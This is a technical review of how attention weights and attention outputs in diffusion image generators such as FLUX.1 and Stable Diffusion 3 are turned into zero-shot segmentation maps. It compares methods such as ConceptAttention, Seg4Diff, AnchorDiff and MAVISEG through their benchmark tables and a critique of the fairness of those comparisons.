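The ablation casts some doubt on the idea that spreading over image values explains the gain. If it did, most of the gain should appear when concepts attend only to the image. But those output maps scored only 2 points above the 59.90 of the attention weights, and their mAP was slightly lower, at 86.73 against 87.23.

How damaging this is depends on how the weights that scored 59.90 were computed. If their queries came from the full concept stream, the comparison is unfair to the outputs, which were computed without attention among concepts. That attention may improve the queries too, in which case the image-only stream would also give worse weight maps, perhaps much worse. The ablation doesn't test weight maps from the image-only stream. If they scored about as well as those from the full stream, the derivation would explain only a small part of the gap.

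Stable Diffusion poses a second problem. Zhang and Zhang also ran ConceptAttention without its softmax across words, and on ImageNet-Segmentation it did worse than the attention weights of either generator:

| mIoU | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 67.92 | 61.97 |
| Outputs, no softmax | 58.87 | 58.68 |
| Outputs, softmax with background words | 68.75 | 72.04 |

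On FLUX.1, outputs without the softmax did better than weights with the softmax. On these two models, the outputs do better only when the softmax compares the concept with "grass" and "sky". Outputs of unrelated patches are quite similar, at 41.80% for object and background, so a raw output map may have a high baseline everywhere that the softmax then removes. Zhang and Zhang don't specify whether they applied a softmax across words to their attention weights, which could explain part of the difference.

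They also found that filling in an object barely requires outputs. Their method starts from the most attended patch and spreads outwards through similar ones. On the look-alike pictures with Stable Diffusion 3, it scored 64.13 when it used both measures of similarity, 63.01 with the similarity of attention rows alone, and 7.63 with the similarity of outputs alone. This isn't an entirely fair test of output maps, since their method repeats the spreading 160 times and an output map does it once. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that outputs hold information about objects that weights lack. The weights between patches seem to hold that information too, but maps of a word's attention don't use them.

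Output maps still have holes. Chakraborty and colleagues list hollow interiors among the typical faults of ConceptAttention, and they improved its maps by spreading scores between patches with similar features. If the derivation is right, the output map already spreads scores this way once, but one round is not enough to fill the holes, and their method repeats it.

The account is plausible as a description of what the dot product does, since that part is algebra, but it is unclear whether it explains most of the 11 points. An experiment with FLUX.1 could settle this with little compute, because a single pass yields everything needed. It would score the concept's weights $A_c^{T}$, then $VV^{T}A_c^{T}$, then $A_xA_c^{T}$, then the full product, using the same concept tokens and blocks each time. The differences between the four scores would show how much each step contributes.

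### Whether the baseline was fair

"Raw cross attention" could refer to several maps, and Helbling and colleagues are inconsistent about which one they used. Their definition takes the queries from prompt tokens, but the caption of their table comparing weights, values and outputs refers to concept vectors. That table's row for weights with softmax is identical to the row for FLUX.1's cross-attention in their main comparison (74.92 accuracy, 59.90 mIoU and 87.23 mAP). The two rows must describe the same maps, so one of the two descriptions is wrong.

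The queries seem more likely to have come from the concept tokens than from the prompt, because the value vectors and outputs in the comparison belong to concept tokens, and the Hugging Face demo also draws its attention-weight maps for the listed concepts. If so, the comparison is a good one, because the token stays the same and only the space changes. If the queries came from the prompt, the token changed as well, and some of the 11 points could come from the change of token.

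How one computes the attention weights matters more than one might expect. Zhang and Zhang tested two versions on their look-alike pictures, counting only the pixels of the labelled objects. One version averaged the weights of injected concept tokens over all layers. They call the other simply "cross-attention".

| | SD 3 mIoU | SD 3 mAP | SD 3.5 mIoU | SD 3.5 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of concept tokens | 34.61 | 71.66 | 29.91 | 80.11 |
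| "Cross-attention" | 33.93 | 83.70 | 28.37 | 88.06 |
| ConceptAttention | 38.24 | 80.63 | 39.97 | 88.73 |

Outputs score higher than both versions of the attention weights on mIoU. On mAP, they beat the concept tokens' weights by about 9 points but are level with or behind the other version. Outputs therefore appear to rank patches much better than weights do only when the baseline is the concept tokens' weights, the weaker of the two.

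Attention-weight maps also suffer from equal averaging. Producing one map per word means merging many heads and blocks, and an equal average includes heads that track position or texture and ignore the word. Output maps are also averaged over blocks, but within each block, heads with long value vectors already count for more. Helbling and colleagues' result therefore compares outputs with *averaged* weights, and a good choice of layers or heads might still close the gap. *Seg4Diff* already comes close to ConceptAttention on some datasets by choosing its layers.

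### Sharpness and vocabulary are separate advantages

Helbling and colleagues prefer their maps because the maps are sharper and work for words outside the prompt. The second advantage comes from the concept tokens rather than the outputs, since attention-weight maps made with the same tokens also work for such words. Zhang and Zhang, for example, use only the attention weights of injected tokens to find their starting patch.

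The reverse combination would use prompt tokens to make output maps. FLUX.1 already computes an attention output, $o_p$, for every prompt token. The dot product of $o_p$ with the patches' outputs would give an output map for any word in the prompt without adding tokens. Helbling and colleagues' tables don't include this map. It would be useful because prompt tokens take part in generating the picture and concept tokens don't. If it were as sharp as ConceptAttention's maps, anyone studying how FLUX.1 responds to its own prompt wouldn't need the concept stream.

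## Attention-weight maps from selected layers and heads

The 11-point gap that Helbling and colleagues measured on FLUX.1 might come from averaging over many heads and blocks rather than from the attention weights themselves. *Seg4Diff* (NeurIPS 2025), which takes its maps from a single block of Stable Diffusion 3, provides the best evidence for this.

### One block of Stable Diffusion 3

*Seg4Diff* generated images from 50 prompts and recorded the attention in every block. Image patches outnumbered text tokens by about 40 to 1, but they still gave text a disproportionate share of their attention. Text tokens mostly attended to other text. The paper therefore studied the image-to-text region.

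Block 9 stood out on two measurements, neither of which needs hand-drawn masks. The first was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In most blocks, the main differences between patches reflected their position in the picture, but in block 9 they reflected which object a patch belonged to. The second was the length of the value vectors, which affects how much a token adds to a patch's output. In block 9, the text tokens had much longer value vectors than the patches.

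To test whether block 9 matters for generation, the team blurred its image-to-text weights along the text tokens and generated the images again. The blur spans five tokens and, with the team's settings, is close to an equal average. A patch with a weight of 0.5 on "dog" and none on the neighbouring tokens ends up with about 0.1 each on "dog", the two tokens before it and the two after it. The patch's total weight on the text stays the same, but its link to a particular word is mostly gone.

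Blurring block 9 produced pictures that didn't fit the prompt, while blurring other blocks mostly preserved the content. The team also used the blur to steer generation, running the model with and without it at each step and pushing the prediction away from the blurred version:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon + s(\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon})$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the normal prediction, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the prediction with the blur, and $s$ sets the strength of the push. This reportedly improved the images substantially.

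This experiment can't be run on ConceptAttention's concept tokens, because the image tokens never attend to them. *Seg4Diff* has an advantage here because it reads attention weights that the generator uses. But the blur disrupts attention for every word at once, so it shows that the block affects the generated image without showing that the weights in the map for "dog" are responsible for the dog in it.

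### From weights to masks

To segment a photograph, *Seg4Diff* adds noise to match the level at step 8 of a 28-step run, where the mixture is still mostly noise. It writes the names of the classes in the photograph into the prompt, runs the model once and averages the image-to-text weights over the heads of block 9. If a name has several tokens, it averages their maps, so names like "traffic light" don't need to be shortened. It then assigns each pixel the class with the highest score.

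The direction of attention could matter as much as the choice of block. In the image-to-text region, the softmax at each patch runs over all the words, so the words compete for each patch. In the text-to-image region, which Helbling and colleagues define as their baseline, the softmax runs over patches, and the words don't compete until a later step. *Seg4Diff* found that image-to-text maps covered objects more completely, while text-to-image maps often showed only part of them. The evidence is a set of example images, so the size of the effect is unknown.

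Comparing ways to scale the weights supports the idea that competition between words helps. Scores taken after the attention softmax gave an mIoU of 89.0 on PASCAL VOC and 61.8 on COCO-Object, against 83.2 and 55.1 for the raw query–key products. Within one head, the softmax can't change which word scores highest at a patch, so the gain must come from how the scores are combined afterwards, mainly across heads. A head with very large products can dominate an average of raw scores, but after the softmax it can add at most 1. Rescaling each word's map to the range 0 to 1 lowered the COCO-Object score to 57.0, probably because this removes real differences in strength between words.

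The table shows the team's main results, with mIoU in percent. CorrCLIP adapts CLIP for segmentation without training.

| Dataset | *Seg4Diff*, Stable Diffusion 3 | *Seg4Diff*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | *Seg4Diff*, FLUX.1-dev | DiffSegmenter, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CorrCLIP, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 89.2 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 66.4 | 91.8 |
| COCO-Object | 62.0 | 57.8 | 50.6 | 40.0 | 52.7 |
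| Pascal-Context | 49.0 | 43.4 | 38.2 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| ADE20K | 34.2 | 30.7 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 28.8 |
| Cityscapes | 26.5 | 23.8 | 17.1 | 12.4 | 49.9 |

The VOC score is much less impressive than it looks, because these tests exclude the background class and *Seg4Diff* chooses only among the classes it knows are present. If a photograph contains one class, every pixel gets that label, so every scored pixel is correct whatever the map looks like. Perhaps two thirds of the VOC photographs contain only one class. In a test that included the background, Chakraborty and colleagues measured only 46.7 on VOC. The comparison with CorrCLIP is also uneven, because the CLIP methods had to choose from the full list of classes.

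The length of the class list could also affect *Seg4Diff*'s 13-point lead over ConceptAttention on ADE20K. Chakraborty and colleagues describe listing all 150 classes for every image, which should make the task much harder than listing only the classes present, as *Seg4Diff* does. Yet they measured 35.0 for *Seg4Diff*, almost the same as the 34.2 that *Seg4Diff* reports. The 150 names also don't fit into the 77 text tokens that *Seg4Diff* normally uses. If Chakraborty and colleagues instead listed only the classes present, part of the lead came from the shorter list.

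The FLUX.1-dev results count more against using attention weights. Blocks 12 and 17 stand out in that model much as block 9 does in Stable Diffusion 3, yet FLUX.1-dev scores 6 to 11 points lower than Stable Diffusion 3 on every dataset. Selected weights therefore do best on Stable Diffusion 3, where Zhang and Zhang found that even unselected weights came close to output maps. It is unclear whether selection would close the larger gap between weights and output maps on FLUX.1.

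The team also found that the attention weights separate regions without any class names. With an empty prompt, the text slots contain only padding tokens, but the maps for individual padding tokens still highlight coherent objects or parts. A weight map for "dog" may therefore partly reflect a grouping of patches that exists regardless of the word. Optional fine-tuning on 10,000 images with masks, which trains block 9's attention weights to match the masks, raised the ADE20K score only from 34.2 to 35.2.

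### Choosing heads by concept

Within block 9, individual heads often highlight different parts of an object, such as a bear's ears or legs, and their average covers the whole animal. A single head may therefore miss part of the object, so *Seg4Diff* gains from averaging over heads, although it avoids averaging over blocks.

In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, a team at Seoul National University selected heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net. During random image generation, words for 34 concepts compete in each head, and the concept with the most attention gets a point for that head. Heads with many points for "Animals" count as relevant to animals. The team then made maps for 100 generated pictures of animals and compared them with masks from Grounded-SAM, a segmentation model. The table gives mIoU in percent at three thresholds:

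| Heads averaged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most relevant | 74.36 | 70.01 | 53.86 |
| 30 most relevant | 76.98 | 77.65 | 67.85 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.69 | 74.12 | 63.15 |
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.90 | 75.40 | 62.61 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.54 | 61.72 | 46.49 |

Relevant heads clearly make better maps than irrelevant ones. But the gain over a plain average of all 128 heads is small, about 2 points at the best threshold, and using only 20 heads did worse than that average. The team also chose to use 30 heads based on the same 100 pictures, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would on new ones.

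Averaging the maps can hide the fact that a word has different meanings in different parts of the network. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map of "mouse" from the animal heads highlighted only the animal, and the map from the electronics heads highlighted only the device. DAAM's average highlighted both.

### Letting an average choose the head

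*HEADHUNTER* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, picks one head for each image and word. It makes its maps from attention outputs, so it is evidence for selecting heads but not for using attention weights. For each head, it takes the dot products between the patches' outputs and the concept vectors before the network joins the heads. FLUX.1-dev has 24 heads in each of its 19 dual-stream blocks, so every word has 456 candidate maps.

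Without a true mask, the method ranks the candidate heads against a guide mask. To build the guide, it makes a standard ConceptAttention map from all the heads together, using a list with the target word, "background" and nouns for the surroundings, such as "grass" and "sky". The patches where the target scores highest form the guide mask. For each candidate head, the method makes a map using only the target and "background", then thresholds it at its own mean. It selects the head whose mask overlaps most with the guide, averaged over object and background.

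A selected head can be better than its guide. Suppose patches 1 to 3 of ten show a dog, but the guide also includes patch 4. The table shows the mean overlap for the guide and three heads:

| Mask | Patches | Overlap with guide | Overlap with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 1–4 | 100% | 80% |
| Head A | 1–3 | 80% | 100% |
| Head B | 1–4, 7 | 82% | 66% |
| Head C | 1–4, 7, 8 | 67% | 54% |

With only heads A and C, the method picks A and corrects the guide's mistake. With head B added, the method picks B by a narrow margin, and the result is worse than the guide. Selection therefore works best when the errors in the average don't recur in any single head.

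On single-class VOC photographs, *HEADHUNTER* reports an mIoU of 81.2, against 76.9 for the average of 24 heads. The most frequently chosen head was chosen for only 2.2% of the images, so users could not rely on a single head. The method recovers 91% of the score obtained by choosing the best head using the true masks, which puts that score at about 89. Some of the gap between 81.2 and 89 is luck, because the best of 456 imperfect maps will often fit a mask well by chance.

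The preprint follows Helbling and colleagues' protocol only in part:

| | ConceptAttention | *HEADHUNTER* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev |
| Source of the map | Last ten dual-stream blocks | One head from any dual-stream block |
| Threshold | Mean | Otsu |
| Added words | Fixed background list | "Background", plus scene nouns for the guide |
| Single-class VOC, mIoU / mAP | 76.45 / 90.19 | 81.2 / 91.7 |
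| ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU / mAP | 71.04 / 90.45 | 73.2 / 85.3 |

Otsu's method sets the threshold that best divides the values into two groups, which suits some maps better than a threshold at the mean. The datasets have the same names in both papers, and the splits are probably the same, but *HEADHUNTER* doesn't state how many photographs it used for this test. Its figures for ConceptAttention match those in the first version of Helbling and colleagues' paper, so they appear to be copied rather than measured again under the new settings.

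The scene nouns could matter most. Without them, the VOC score falls from 81.2 to 69.3, well below ConceptAttention's. For generated images, a language model supplies the nouns along with the prompt, but the preprint doesn't explain where they come from for photographs. If they are matched to each photograph, they give the method information that ConceptAttention's fixed list lacks.

The comparison with the 24-head average is therefore better evidence than the one with ConceptAttention's published score. It suggests that selecting a head adds about 4 points on VOC. On ImageNet-Segmentation, the selected head scores 2 points higher than ConceptAttention on mIoU but 5 points lower on mAP, so its masks are better and its ranking of the patches is worse.

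*Seg4Diff*'s finding that heads cover only parts of an object may be consistent with this. A head's weights may highlight only a bear's ears, but its outputs also include the values of patches elsewhere on the bear. If outputs spread attention between similar patches, as the algebra suggests, a head's output map could cover the whole object even when its weight map covers only part of it.

### Combining weights and outputs

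To follow a written instruction, an image-editing model must find the right object in the picture. *Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two such models, FLUX.2-klein and Step1X-Edit, to find objects from descriptions. A description may single out one of several similar objects, so a map for the noun alone isn't enough. The method turns the description into an instruction to remove the object, but reads the model after one denoising step without making the edit.

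An editing model receives a clean copy of the image as well as the noisy one it is working on. He et al. sum the clean patches' attention to the text over all the words of the instruction and all blocks. This gives a rough map of where the instruction applies. They then multiply this map by the attention weights between patches, which spreads high scores to related patches.

The method uses attention outputs only in its last step. It averages the outputs of patches that score above 0.8 to get a typical vector for the object, and averages those of the other patches to get one for the background. It then labels each location as object or background, depending on which vector it resembles more. The table shows how the mIoU for Step1X-Edit rises with each step. Here mIoU is the average overlap for the described object alone, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

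| Map | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to text | 39.44 | 32.03 | 40.11 |
| Spread between patches | 53.36 | 43.82 | 51.04 |
| Comparison of outputs | 57.56 | 48.50 | 54.52 |

Spreading adds 11 to 14 points, and the attention outputs add another 3 to 5. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using more of the attention weights, although thresholds may explain some of it. He et al. scaled both weight maps to the range 0 to 1 and then thresholded them at 0.5, which puts a map with a few very high values at a disadvantage.

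Adding the outputs still improves results on all three datasets. In one example, the weights highlight only a child's blue shirt, but comparing outputs recovers the whole child. He et al. describe the two signals as complementary, with attention showing where to look and outputs showing what belongs to the object. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test what the weights add to the outputs, and it includes no map made from concept vectors.

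The method is more similar to ConceptAttention than it looks. Both use attention to find some of the right patches, then compare vectors to find the rest. ConceptAttention pools the values of patches that a word attends to into a concept vector, while He and colleagues pool the outputs of patches that attend strongly to the instruction.

Their results also cast doubt on using attention weights from only the dual-stream blocks. Weights from these blocks gave much worse maps than weights from the deeper single-stream blocks, which did about as well as all blocks together. If the same is true of FLUX.1, Helbling and colleagues took their attention weights from the blocks that give the worst maps. An editing model with a clean copy of the image may behave differently from FLUX.1, so this needs testing on FLUX.1.

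### Outputs and weights under the same selection

On FLUX.1, maps from attention outputs outperform maps from attention weights when both are plain averages over the dual-stream blocks. It is less clear whether they still do when specific blocks or heads are selected, because selection can improve both kinds of map. Comparing *Seg4Diff*'s chosen block with ConceptAttention's average over several blocks favors the weights, because only they benefit from selection. Comparing *HEADHUNTER*'s chosen head with averaged weights favors the outputs for the same reason.

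A fair test of attention outputs against attention weights would use the same generator, layers and protocol for both. One pass through FLUX.1 could provide an output map and a weight map for every word and head. The same pass could also provide the image-to-text weights that *Seg4Diff* uses, even though patches don't attend to concept tokens. The program would multiply the patches' queries by the concepts' keys and store the scores without using them to update the image.

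Researchers could then apply the same three rules to both attention weights and attention outputs: average everything, choose one block using separate photographs, or choose one head per image with a guide. The word lists and thresholds would have to match, and mAP would show whether any difference came only from the threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues' framework would suit this test because it accepts scores from attention weights or outputs in the same format. The 11-point gap would be due to the outputs themselves if it remained after selection, and mainly to the averaging if it disappeared.

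## Typical errors in the maps and methods that repair them

Choosing a good block or head raises a map's average score, but some errors recur in maps from both attention weights and attention outputs. The table lists the most common ones.

| Error | Example | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Concept leakage | The "lion" map also covers a tiger | The two animals have similar attention outputs |
| Hollow interior | A dog's outline is bright but its flank is dark | Patches in the middle match the word only weakly |
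| Bleeding edge | The "dog" map runs onto the sofa | Patches near the boundary take in values from both sides |
| Confused words | A horse has the right outline but the label "cow" | The two concept vectors point in similar directions |
| Missing thin part | A bicycle's frame disappears | The frame is barely wider than a patch |
| No clear region | The map for "romantic" covers much of the scene | The word doesn't name an object |

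### Leakage between similar objects

Zhang and Zhang built their look-alike pictures, the Multi-Concept Confusion Dataset, to measure leakage. Some come from FLUX.1-dev and the image generator Seedream, and others from the web. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, located each object, and SAM 2, a segmentation model, drew the masks, which Zhang and Zhang inspected by hand.

Each object in a picture is the target in turn. In a picture of a lion and a tiger, a good map for the lion has high values on the lion and low values on the tiger, and the background doesn't count. Besides mIoU and mAP, Zhang and Zhang report the non-target activation ratio (NAR), which is the share of the map's total value on the labelled objects that falls on objects other than the target. A map with the same values on two objects of equal size has an NAR of 50%.

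The repair method AnchorDiff uses the concept word only to choose a starting patch, called the anchor. It runs the generator once to record how patches attend to one another, and again with concept tokens added. For the concept "lion", the anchor is the patch that the "lion" token attends to most, and AnchorDiff discards the rest of that token's attention map.

AnchorDiff then builds a graph of the image patches. It links the 2% of patch pairs that distribute their attention over the image most similarly. With 4,096 patches, this gives each patch about 82 links on average. Each link's strength is the cosine similarity of the two patches' attention outputs.

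The method puts a value of 1 on the anchor and 0 everywhere else, then spreads this value along the links 160 times:

$$s^{(n+1)} = \hat{W}^{T} s^{(n)}$$

The matrix $\hat{W}$ holds the link strengths, scaled so that each row sums to one. In each round, every patch passes its value to its linked patches in proportion to link strength. Scaling the final values to the range 0 to 1 and thresholding them at their mean gives the mask.

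Zhang and Zhang's measurements help explain why so many links must be removed. Output similarity averages 79.40% within an object and 67.27% between look-alikes. If a lion and a tiger are the same size and value that starts on the lion spreads in these proportions, only 54% of it is on the lion after one round and 50.3% after two, so the map barely distinguishes the two animals. With the weaker links removed, the averages fall to 10.14% and 0.04%, so 99.6% of the value is on the lion after one round and 96% after ten. Some leakage still builds up, and in Zhang and Zhang's tests the mIoU declined after about 160 rounds while the NAR kept rising.

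| | mIoU, SD 3 | mIoU, SD 3.5 | mAP, SD 3 | mAP, SD 3.5 | NAR, SD 3 | NAR, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 38.24 | 39.97 | 80.63 | 88.73 | 32.95 | 26.36 |
| *Seg4Diff* | 44.56 | 46.57 | 82.06 | 84.22 | 22.47 | 19.08 |
| AnchorDiff | 64.13 | 68.85 | 87.27 | 89.38 | 16.86 | 12.21 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, AnchorDiff's masks are far better than ConceptAttention's, but its mAP is less than 1 point higher. ConceptAttention's maps rank the lion above the tiger nearly as often as AnchorDiff's do. Suppose a "lion" map gives the lion 0.9, the tiger 0.6 and the background 0.1, and each animal fills a fifth of the picture. The mask keeps values above the mean, which is 0.36, so it includes both animals, and the NAR is 40%. Raising every value to the fourth power doesn't change the ranking, but the tiger now falls below the mean and the NAR drops to 16%. Much of AnchorDiff's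 improvement on this generator could therefore come from a better spread of values. On Stable Diffusion 3, where the mAP rises by almost 7 points, the ranking clearly improves too.

To separate a lion from a tiger, a user would probably list both words and label each patch with the word that scores higher. This rule might remove much of the leakage without a graph, but Zhang and Zhang don't report scores for it.

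One of their scores is also impossible under their definition of the metric. The table gives an mAP of 9.06 for the Stable Diffusion 3 version that keeps all the links, but even the worst possible ranking would average about 27%. A random ranking would score about 45%, which is the average target's share of the labelled area, since the shares add up to one in each picture and there are 2,842 targets in 1,272 pictures. The code may count background pixels or give blank maps a zero, in which case the scores don't measure leakage alone.

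The choice of blocks also matters a great deal. Zhang and Zhang tried 28 pairs of blocks for the graph on each generator, using the same pictures as in the main results. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the mIoU ranged from 39.29 to 68.85, so the worst pair did no better than ConceptAttention. The main text gives blocks 10 and 23 as the setting for this generator, but the appendix attributes the 68.85 to blocks 23 and 31.

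AnchorDiff also leads on photographs of single objects. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reaches an mIoU of 77.29 on ImageNet-Segmentation and 81.53 on single-class VOC, about 5 and 10 points above ConceptAttention with the same generator. It doesn't need background words, and adding them changed its ImageNet-Segmentation score by at most 0.25 points.

Zhang and Zhang acknowledge two kinds of failure. If the anchor is on the wrong object, which happened for about one target in ten on their dataset, the method closely outlines that object instead of the target. And because each word has only one anchor, the value may never reach a second object of the same class elsewhere in the picture. If a picture has three separate sheep of equal size, a perfect outline of one would have an IoU of only 33% for "sheep". Zhang and Zhang suggest using several anchors, but the method would then have to determine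 how many sheep there are.

### Hollow interiors, bleeding edges and confused words

MAVISEG, the refinement method from Chakraborty and colleagues, works on the whole map instead of a single patch. It needs only a score for each patch and concept pair, and a feature vector for each patch. For ConceptAttention, these vectors are the patches' attention outputs. The method has three steps, each of which addresses a different weakness.

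The first step averages scores and features over three timesteps. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that noisy timesteps contain the coarse layout and later timesteps contain the interior detail, so using a single timestep misses some of the evidence.

The second step adds a visual prototype for each concept, to help when two words have similar vectors but name things that look different. A map can locate a horse correctly and still score it higher for "cow". MAVISEG takes 300 unlabelled photographs, selects the 2% of patches in each that score highest for "horse", and averages their features to form the "horse" prototype. Each new patch is then also scored by its similarity to the prototypes, and these scores are halved and added to the word scores. If a patch has word scores of 2.0 for "cow" and 1.8 for "horse", and prototype scores of 0.6 and 1.4, the totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the patch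 is labelled "horse".

The method's weakness is that it can gather the wrong patches. It has no labels, so it takes the most horse-like patches from every photograph, including those without a horse. If 20 of the 300 photographs contain one, the other 280 still contribute to the "horse" prototype. The method also selects patches with the scores it is supposed to correct, so horses that wrongly score high for "cow" can end up in the "cow" prototype. Chakraborty and colleagues found that taking 20% of the patches in each photograph instead of 2% made the prototypes more alike, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.62 to 0.75.

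The third step spreads scores between patches with similar features. Each patch is linked to its 60 nearest neighbours in feature space, wherever they are in the picture, and the scores go through 30 rounds of

$$F^{(t+1)} = 0.9\,P F^{(t)} + 0.1\,\tilde{S}$$

where $\tilde{S}$ holds the scores from the second step and $P$ the scaled link strengths. Take a patch in the middle of a dog that scores 0.2 lower for "dog" than for "sofa", while its neighbours score 1.0 and 0.8 higher for "dog". If we treat $P$ as a plain average, one round changes the patch's margin to 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.79 in favour of "dog", which fills the hole. Returning to the original scores in every round keeps the values from drifting too far, a safeguard that AnchorDiff's spreading lacks.

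Chakraborty and colleagues tested every combination of the steps on PASCAL VOC with ConceptAttention's maps:

| Steps used | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 71.1 |
| Timesteps | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Prototypes | 51.8 | 73.5 |
| Spreading | 56.4 | 75.5 |
| Timesteps and prototypes | 53.9 | 74.5 |
| Timesteps and spreading | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| Prototypes and spreading | 56.2 | 77.3 |
| All three | 57.4 | 77.7 |

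Spreading alone provides 3.7 points of the 4.7-point gain. Prototypes lower the mIoU when used alone and add only 0.4 points when combined with the other two steps, though they consistently raise the mAP. So they improve the ranking within each concept's map but do little to fix the choice between concepts, which was their purpose.

Averaging timesteps takes two extra passes through FLUX.1 and triples the running time, while the other steps take 12 milliseconds per image. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend keeping spreading and prototypes when speed matters. For masks, spreading alone is slightly better.

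Chakraborty and colleagues set these options using VOC's validation masks, the same ones behind the scores. This probably explains little of the gain, since most of the settings hardly matter. Varying the number of neighbours from 15 to 240 changed the mIoU by only 0.8 points. The same settings also improved both kinds of map on all six benchmarks:

| mIoU | ConceptAttention | Refined | *Seg4Diff* | Refined |
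|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 52.7 | 57.4 | 46.7 | 53.2 |
| Pascal-Context | 44.6 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| ADE20K | 22.2 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Cityscapes | 19.0 | 23.1 | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| COCO-Object | 31.3 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| COCO-Stuff | 30.8 | 35.7 | 29.4 | 33.8 |

The average gain is 4.0 points for ConceptAttention and 4.5 for *Seg4Diff*, which is good evidence that spreading helps whether the scores come from outputs or weights. But the abstract's claim that weak maps gain most doesn't hold across datasets. For both methods, VOC and Pascal-Context are among the three datasets with the largest gains, although their maps were already the strongest. ADE20K gains only about 2 points. Refined ConceptAttention still scores lower than unrefined *Seg4Diff* on ADE20K and Cityscapes.

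There is less evidence on bleeding edges. Chakraborty and colleagues show examples where refinement sharpens a boundary, but they don't score boundary pixels separately. With 60 neighbours, about 72% of a class's link strength in their graph stays within the class, and the rest leads outside it. Adding neighbours raised the mIoU but lowered the mAP, because the extra links fill in more of each object but also carry scores into other classes. They didn't test MAVISEG on look-alike objects, where links between classes would cause the most errors.

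### Thin objects

Spreading does little for objects without much interior. On VOC, trains gained 11.1 points and buses 9.4, while bicycles gained 0.2, chairs gained 1.0, and potted plants lost 0.9. Differences in starting score don't explain this, since among the seven classes with the weakest maps, the three thin ones gained 0.1 points on average and the four solid ones gained 4.6.

Some of this error comes from patch size. If a pole is narrower than a patch, no rule for spreading scores can separate the pole from the background within that patch. Processing the image at a higher resolution might help more, but it would require a larger attention matrix.

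### Words that name no object

An adjective or a verb may have no outline for its map to match. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025), a study of attention maps in the video generator Wan, found that the map for "cat" followed the animal, but the map for "romantic" was much more diffuse. As with the adjectives in DAAM's tests, a diffuse map is not necessarily an error. Verbs are easier to judge, since a map for "walking" should mark whoever is walking, and only while they walk.

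For motion words, *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept vector with the output of an image patch. Its method, GramCol, finds the patch in each video frame whose query best matches the word's key, and scores every other patch by the dot product of its attention output with that patch's output. There is no softmax across words, so one patch can score high for both "leg" and "walking". For motion words, the method uses only the five heads per layer whose outputs differ most between frames. On the video model CogVideoX-5B, these maps score 0.62 out of 1 in the paper's supplement, against 0.45 for ConceptAttention. With all 48 heads the score is 0.46, so nearly all of the gain comes from choosing heads. The scores are ratings by a language model, OpenAI's o3-pro, which makes them less reliable than mIoU. Its average ratings correlated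 at 0.75 with those of five people.

GramCol can also mark a motion that never happens. In one example, the map for "breaking" highlights an egg that doesn't break in the generated video. In another, the person throwing a snowball is outside the frame, and the map for "throwing" marks the fox, the snowball's intended target. The method always starts from the best-matching patch, so it can't return an empty map. A bright region shows what the model associates with the motion, which may differ from what happens in the video.

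### Whether the information is lost in the read-out

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that much of the information missing from the masks is "lost on the way to the mask rather than absent from the model". Some of it certainly is, since spreading adds 3.7 points on VOC using only scores and features from the same pass. AnchorDiff's comparison shows that a poor mask can come from a map with a good ranking, and *HEADHUNTER*'s results suggest that a single head can give a better map than the average of all heads.

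The word "much" is harder to support. The full method closes about 10% of the gap between ConceptAttention's score and a perfect one on VOC, and about 3% on ADE20K. The information needed to close the rest could be missing from FLUX.1's features, too fine for its patches, or present in a form that spreading can't recover. The prototypes don't count as information from the same pass, since they come from 300 other photographs.

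Spreading could also improve a map without recovering anything that FLUX.1 represents about the word. Patches that look alike usually belong to the same object, so any rule that evens out scores between similar patches will remove some noise. One could test this by spreading the same scores over a graph built from pixel colours, or from the features of another network such as DINO. If colours did nearly as well, most of the gain would come from this general regularity in photographs. Chakraborty and colleagues' ablations don't include this comparison.

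A more direct test would train a small classifier on FLUX.1's attention outputs, using photographs with masks. This would no longer be zero-shot, but it would give a lower bound on how much segmentation information the outputs contain. Refined ConceptAttention reaches an mIoU of 24.6 on ADE20K. If the classifier reached 50, the read-out would be the main problem. A score close to 25 would suggest that the information is missing or hard to extract.

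### Whether a refined map still describes the generator

Each repair changes what the map measures, which matters to someone studying FLUX.1 but not to someone who only wants masks. Averaging timesteps is the mildest change, because all the scores still come from FLUX.1, though the result no longer describes any single step. Spreading changes the measurement more, because FLUX.1 doesn't perform those 30 rounds when it processes a picture. If FLUX.1's output for a patch in the middle of the dog fits "sofa" better than "dog", the refined map hides this result, which is visible in the raw map.

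Prototypes make the map depend on other images, so two people who use different image pools can get different maps from the same network, input image and list of words. When Chakraborty and colleagues gathered the prototypes for VOC from ADE20K instead, the gain in mIoU was 59% as large.

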